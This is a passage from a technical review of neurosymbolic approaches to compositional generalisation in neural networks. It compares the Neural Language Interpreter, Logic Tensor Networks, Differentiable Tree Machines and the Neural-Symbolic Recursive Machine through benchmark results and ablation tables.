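An encoder produces the program from the examples. It turns each example into a series of vectors, one for each position in the program (ten in the shift tasks), and averages the vectors at each position over the examples. For each position it then computes logits for 512 possible instructions, and Gumbel-softmax draws a softened choice among them. Only the "skip" instruction has a meaning when training starts. It leaves the list unchanged, so a program can use fewer than ten steps.

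An interpreter then runs the program one instruction at a time. It stores each entry of the list as a set of weights over the possible numbers. At each step it reads the current list and the current instruction, computes logits for every entry of the next list, and softens them with Gumbel-softmax. If s is the weight on the skip instruction, the step produces

new list = s × old list + (1 − s) × computed list

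The same network runs every step with the same weights. Intermediate results have the same format as inputs, so an instruction that works on an input can also work on the output of another instruction. These two features make compositional generalisation substantially easier.

During training, the encoder writes a program from all the examples but one, and the loss compares the program's output with the answer to the example left out. A small penalty encourages the network to reuse instructions:

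expected number of instructions in use = Σ_k [1 − Π_b (1 − p_bk)]

where p_bk is the probability of instruction k at the b-th place that the encoder has to fill. Suppose there are two one-step programs and two instructions. If both programs give the first instruction a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18. If they prefer different instructions, it is 0.91 + 0.91 = 1.82.

A language with only one instruction would minimise this penalty, so Macfarlane and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 0.00001. The penalty also acts mainly on rare instructions. If an instruction has a probability of 0.01 at each of 512 places, it already counts as 0.99 of an instruction in use, and using it more adds almost nothing to the penalty.

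### Searching for a program at test time

The encoder's first program usually fails on a new kind of task, so the network searches for a better one. It keeps its weights fixed and adjusts only the vectors it uses to compute the instruction logits. It starts from 1,024 random variations on the encoder's vectors (8,192 in one task) and runs the resulting programs on the task's examples. It then takes 100 gradient steps to make the correct outputs more likely, while the temperature falls.

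Macfarlane and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they trained the network on shifts of one to five places and tested it on shifts of six to ten. Second, they trained it on shifts of seven to nine places and tested it on shifts of one to three, so it had to find parts of programs it had only been trained on as wholes. Third, they trained it on more than 20 single operations, such as reversing a list, and tested it on two or more in a row. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

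| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Combined operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Language Interpreter with gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| The same, with programs sampled from the encoder | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| The same, with the encoder's first program | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Discrete program, not run step by step | 2% | 0% | 15% |
| The same, with gradient search | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Continuous program with gradient search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
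| Transformer that reads the examples directly | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| The same, with extra training at test time | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Every method scored at least 95% on tasks like those in training. They all trained on the same tasks, so the variety of the training data, which mattered so much on SCAN, cannot explain the gap. The other methods also did not improve when Macfarlane and colleagues gave them more layers to match the interpreter's computation. However, the two shift tests are narrow, with only five new programs in one and three in the other.

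The programs for the first test show how the network reused its instructions.

| Shift | Program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 231 |
| 2 | 231 231 |
| 3 | 231 231 231 |
| 4 | 231 476 231 |
| 5 | 231 476 476 |
| 8 (new) | 231 231 231 231 476 476 |

Instruction 231 shifts the list by one place and instruction 476 by two. The program that shifts the list by eight places is twice as long as any training program shown, but it still fits into the ten available slots. It is not the shortest possible, since four copies of 476 would also work.

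Without the search, the same network scored 0%, 0% and 17%. It had learned instructions that can be recombined, but its encoder had not learned to recombine them, so the new combinations came from the search. On the third test, accuracy rose with both the number of starting points and the number of gradient steps. It is less clear whether the search needs gradients. Sampling programs from the encoder did badly, but Macfarlane and colleagues suggest evolutionary or local search as alternatives that need less compute on harder tasks, and neither requires a differentiable program.

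### Removing one part at a time

Macfarlane and colleagues also removed single parts of the system. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three tests, with the search in place.

| Part removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Gumbel sampling in the encoder | 76% |
| Penalty for using many instructions | 66% |
| Skip instruction | 24% |
| Gumbel sampling in the interpreter | 5% |
| Discrete intermediate results | 5% |
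| Step-by-step execution | 2% |
| Discrete program | 1% |

This is some of the best evidence that discrete choices can help a network recombine what it has learned. Accuracy fell to 1% when the program was continuous, even though the system still had a step-by-step interpreter and a search. This is probably because a search over unrestricted vectors can find one that fits the few examples but that the interpreter can't use correctly on other inputs. A search over mixtures of 512 known instructions has fewer ways to do this.

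But a discrete program was not enough on its own. The discrete model without step-by-step execution scored 2%, 0% and 15% on the three tests, about the same as the models with no discrete program. Searching for a better program barely changed its scores.

Gumbel sampling mattered far more in the interpreter than in the encoder. Macfarlane and colleagues suggest that the encoder can learn to favour one instruction strongly even without sampling. Errors can build up in the interpreter because each step works on the previous step's output. Training with noise probably leads the interpreter to separate its logits widely, so that a small error in one list does not change the next one.

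Removing the penalty causes a large fall, from 97% to 66%, though the paper describes the effect as small. It also reports that the penalty makes no difference to longer shifts and matters most for shorter ones. If the score for combined operations also stayed the same, accuracy on shorter shifts must have fallen from 100% to about 8%. That would make sense, because a network trained only on shifts of seven to nine places can give each one its own instruction unless something rewards it for finding shared parts.

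Training also depended on the temperature schedule. With annealing over 1,000 steps, the network failed even on familiar shifts. It got 41% of them right with 5,000 steps and all of them right with 10,000 or more.

The final program is still soft when it runs. Macfarlane and colleagues do not round it to one-hot instructions, because rounding could make it behave differently from the program the search found. The temperature ends at 0.5, but with 512 options it would have to be below about 0.002 for Maddison and colleagues' guarantee that samples do not concentrate around a blend of all the options. Samples can still be close to one-hot at 0.5 if the logits are far apart, and the neat programs for shifts suggest that they often were. The 99%, 100% and 91% scores are for soft programs, so they do not show that a hardened program would work as well.

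### Harder programs

DeepCoder is a more demanding benchmark in which programs process lists of whole numbers. One program sorts a list, adds 1 to each number, keeps the numbers above 3 and adds them up, which turns the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 into 15. Five tests each leave something different out of training. In one, the model trains on programs of one to four lines and is tested on programs of five lines.

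No method got much more than half the programs right on any test. The Neural Language Interpreter did better than the continuous version on longer programs and on new mixtures of operations. The continuous version did better when the operations came in a new order, or when a known operation had to do something new. Both were competitive with ExeDec, a system that breaks a task into smaller steps. ExeDec trains on the written programs, whereas the two neural methods can train on examples alone.

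The invented language also lacks basic features of a programming language, such as arguments and branches. Each step reads exactly one instruction, so the network cannot have an instruction such as "add k" that works for any k. It can only learn separate instructions for particular numbers or repeat one of them. The rule for "twice" that Lake and Baroni's networks lacked on SCAN needs a slot that any command can fill, which these instructions don't have. Without branches, a program cannot do one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't.

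Macfarlane and colleagues add that the search takes a lot of computation, and that gradients may vanish or explode in longer programs, although they did not see this happen.

### Reading symbols and reasoning with them

A system that works from images has to read the symbols before it can recombine them. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, asked whether a network that reads symbols correctly also reasons well with them in new situations. Their tasks were number puzzles such as Sudoku, shown as small images.

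They extended Logic Tensor Networks, which score rules with fuzzy logic, to work in several steps. The Iterative Logic Tensor Network keeps a table of how likely each cell is to contain each digit. It first fills in the table from the image, then repeats three operations:

1. It scores how well the table satisfies the puzzle's rules, and adjusts the table by gradient descent to satisfy them better.
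2. It applies Gumbel-softmax to each cell, which moves the cell towards a single digit, and combines the result with the previous table.
3. A small network decides whether to stop.

The training loss measures how far the table is from the solution after every round. Shahid and Rothe compared this network with a "grounding-only" one, an ordinary Logic Tensor Network, which goes from the image to the solution in one step. Both networks read about 95% of the training digits correctly. The results table shows how many new puzzles each one solved.

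| What was new in the test | One step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic rules, after training on Sudoku's rules | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need long chains of deduction | 4% | 36% |

Shahid and Rothe report overall accuracies of 51.2% for the iterative network and 11.3% for the other. The three iterative scores average 50%, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The scores in the first row correspond to 31 and 4 puzzles solved out of 50, a gap far too large to be chance.

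Only the third test fits the usual definition of compositional generalisation, in which every part appears in training. The first introduces new digits, and the second adds new rules, which Shahid and Rothe supply to the network at test time. In the first test, both networks identified almost none of the new digits. The iterative network placed images of different digits far enough apart in its internal space to distinguish them, which is all that Sudoku's rules require. A "solved" puzzle in this row therefore seems to be one that satisfies the rules, even if the network gives the digits the wrong names.

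The experiment is good evidence that accurate reading isn't enough. It is weaker evidence for Shahid and Rothe's explanation, that reasoning needs its own training objective, because the iterative network differs from the other in having steps as well as in having a loss after each one. They also didn't test it without Gumbel-softmax, so the results don't show whether near-discrete cells helped.

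A third model received the correct symbols instead of images and trained only on the reasoning. Its task should have been easier, but on average it solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full network. Shahid and Rothe suggest that uncertain readings of the images force the network to learn more robust reasoning. This is plausible, but the result is surprising enough that it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

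### Tree operations supplied in advance

Designers can also build general operations into a network, so that it only has to learn when to use them. Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) do this for trees in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*. Their Differentiable Tree Machine has three operations from the programming language Lisp: take the left branch of a tree, take the right branch, or join two trees under a new root.

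The machine stores a tree as a tensor product representation, the format that McCoy and colleagues fitted to language models, with positions in the tree as the roles. This turns each of the three operations into a fixed matrix calculation that works on any tree within a maximum depth. At each step, a Transformer chooses weights for the operations and for the trees in memory:

new tree = w₁ left(T₁) + w₂ right(T₂) + w₃ join(T₃, T₄)

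The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to 1, and each T is a mixture of the trees produced so far. The machine stores the new tree in memory, and the tree from the last step is the answer.

One task was to translate between sentences in the active voice and logical formulas. The machine got 100% right in all five training runs, both with adjectives not in the training data and with longer strings of adjectives in new positions. Four other networks, including a Transformer and two designed for trees, got none of the new adjectives right and at most 10% of the new structures.

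When Soulos and colleagues had the machine learn its three operations instead of supplying them, it still got 99% of the sentences with new adjectives right, but its accuracy on new structures fell from 100% to 35%. The operations it learned worked on the trees in its training data, but not equally well everywhere in a larger tree.

The original machine needs trees as both input and output, and its memory use grows quickly with their depth. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, store only the tree positions that contain something and add ways to handle ordinary sequences. On SCAN, they used only the "join" operation to build the output. The table gives the best of five runs.

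| SCAN test | Transformer | Tree machine, outputs parsed into trees | Tree machine, outputs not parsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word seen in only one training command | 8% | 99% | 87% |
| Longer outputs | 7% | 75% | 6% |
| Very different combinations of words | 2% | 3% | 0% |

The machine generalised to longer outputs only when a hand-written parser had arranged the training outputs as trees. The built-in operation did not help in the last test, where each word is as common in training as in testing but the combinations of words differ as much as possible.

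Another task was to translate small computer programs from one language to another. The training programs used only the variable names x and y, and the test replaced x with z. This is a fairly direct test of whether a rule works regardless of what fills its slot. The tree machine got 61% right and the Transformer 3%.

On GeoQuery, a set of questions in ordinary English to translate into database queries, the tree machine did worse than the Transformer on every test. It scored 73% against 88% on familiar types of question, and 20% against 79% on questions with new patterns. GeoQuery has only about 500 training examples, and Soulos and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences on it, but the gap on new patterns is 59 points. Providing the three operations does not guarantee that the Transformer controlling the tree machine will learn when to use them.

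### Learning by search over symbols

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call it a misconception that the symbolic part of a neurosymbolic system must be differentiable. For example, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization*, train the Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine by searching over symbols, without using Gumbel-softmax or passing gradients through its programs.

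The machine has three parts. A neural network reads the input as a row of symbols, a parser arranges the symbols in a tree, and a short program for each symbol computes that symbol's value from the values below it in the tree. Given a handwritten 2 + 3 × 9, the machine should multiply 3 by 9 and then add 2.

Training provides only the final answer, 29. Suppose the machine groups the symbols wrongly, adds first and gets 45. It then searches for a small change that would give 29, such as reading one symbol differently, rearranging the tree or changing a value. Each part is then trained separately on the corrected version, as if a person had labelled it. A wrong correction can also give 29, so the risk of reasoning shortcuts remains.

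The machine scored 100% on all four SCAN tests that Li and colleagues used, including the "jump" test and the test with longer outputs. It also scored 100% on PCFG, a set of commands for rearranging strings of letters. The training commands contained at most eight operations, while the longest test commands contained nine or more. On handwritten arithmetic, the machine scored 76.0% and the best Transformer 53.1%. On expressions that were longer and had larger results than any in training, the machine scored 58.2% and the Transformer 19.0%.

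Its SCAN programs can be read directly. The program for "twice" takes any sequence x and returns x followed by x, which is the rule Lake and Baroni wrote down. The program for "after" takes two sequences and returns the second followed by the first. These programs have slots for their input sequences, unlike the instructions of the Neural Language Interpreter.

Li and colleagues supply the building blocks, which include zero, adding and subtracting one, a test for equality, an if-statement, basic list operations and recursion. They prove that four of these are enough to reproduce any finite set of training data, but the proof does this by building a lookup table of rules such as "if the input is number 1, give answer 1". The machine generalises because each symbol is also restricted to one program, which can use only the values directly below that symbol in the tree.

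An older system, the Neural-Symbolic Stack Machine, also scored 100% on SCAN, but its designers had tailored its operations to that kind of task. It scored about 0% on PCFG because its operations could not express commands that combine two strings. Li and colleagues use more general building blocks, but they expect noisy real-world concepts to slow the search. Their programs also always give one answer, whereas a sentence may have several good translations.

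### What the designers supply

The four main systems start with different kinds of help.

| System | Supplied by the designers | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Language Interpreter | Step-by-step execution and one format for all results | The instructions and the programs |
| Iterative Logic Tensor Network | The rules of each puzzle | How to read the images and apply the rules |
| Differentiable Tree Machine | Three general operations on trees | When to use each operation, and on which trees |
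| Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine | Building blocks, a type of parser and one program per symbol | The symbols, the trees and the programs |

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) draws a related distinction, for systems that translate sentences into meanings, between learning where a rule applies and learning what the rule computes. It argues that the second is the real difficulty, and notes that the designers of successful neurosymbolic parsers supply that knowledge themselves. The tree machine fits this account well, since it lost most of its accuracy on new structures when it had to learn its operations. The Recursive Machine is a partial exception, because it learns what each word computes, although from well-chosen building blocks.

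Designers can also supply the procedure and let the network learn the rules. In *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025) trained three neural modules to simplify formulas. One finds a part that is ready to compute, such as (15 + 5), another computes its value, and the third puts the value back into the formula. The system handled more complex formulas than those in its training data, without a symbolic solver. It beat GPT-4o and matched or beat o1-preview, two language models from 2024 that newer ones have long since overtaken.

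### Which ingredient the ablations credit

Gumbel-softmax helped one of the two systems with the most informative ablations and hurt the other. The Neural Language Interpreter scored 97% with Gumbel-softmax in its interpreter and 5% without it. The Differentiable Tree Machine normally uses a plain softmax, and when Soulos and colleagues replaced this with Gumbel-softmax for choosing operations, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. When they used Gumbel-softmax only for choosing trees, accuracy fell to about 9%. They conclude that blending is essential to their model.

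These results conflict less than they seem to. The tree machine with Gumbel-softmax failed on its training data as well, so the noise prevented it from learning the task, and the experiment doesn't show how a successfully trained version would have generalised. A slower temperature schedule might have helped, as it did for the Neural Language Interpreter. Even without noise or a penalty, the tree machine's choices became one-hot by the end of training, so it blended its options during training but ended with a discrete program.

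Both ablations support the value of an operation that the network can apply repeatedly to its own results. The Neural Language Interpreter scored 2% without step-by-step execution, even though its program was discrete, and the tree machine scored 35% on new structures without operations that work on any tree. The Recursive Machine is built on the same principle and generalises without any relaxation, although Li and colleagues' comparisons with other systems don't show which of its parts is responsible.

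Discrete choices seem to help by keeping each result in a form that the next operation can use. Gumbel-softmax is one way to train such choices, but the tree machine used a plain softmax and the Recursive Machine used a search. Marra and colleagues still describe generalisation from explicit rules and reusable parts as a research direction, and say any benefit depends on whether the built-in knowledge holds in the new setting. The benefit can disappear when the built-in structure is not enough, as GeoQuery and the most difficult SCAN test show.
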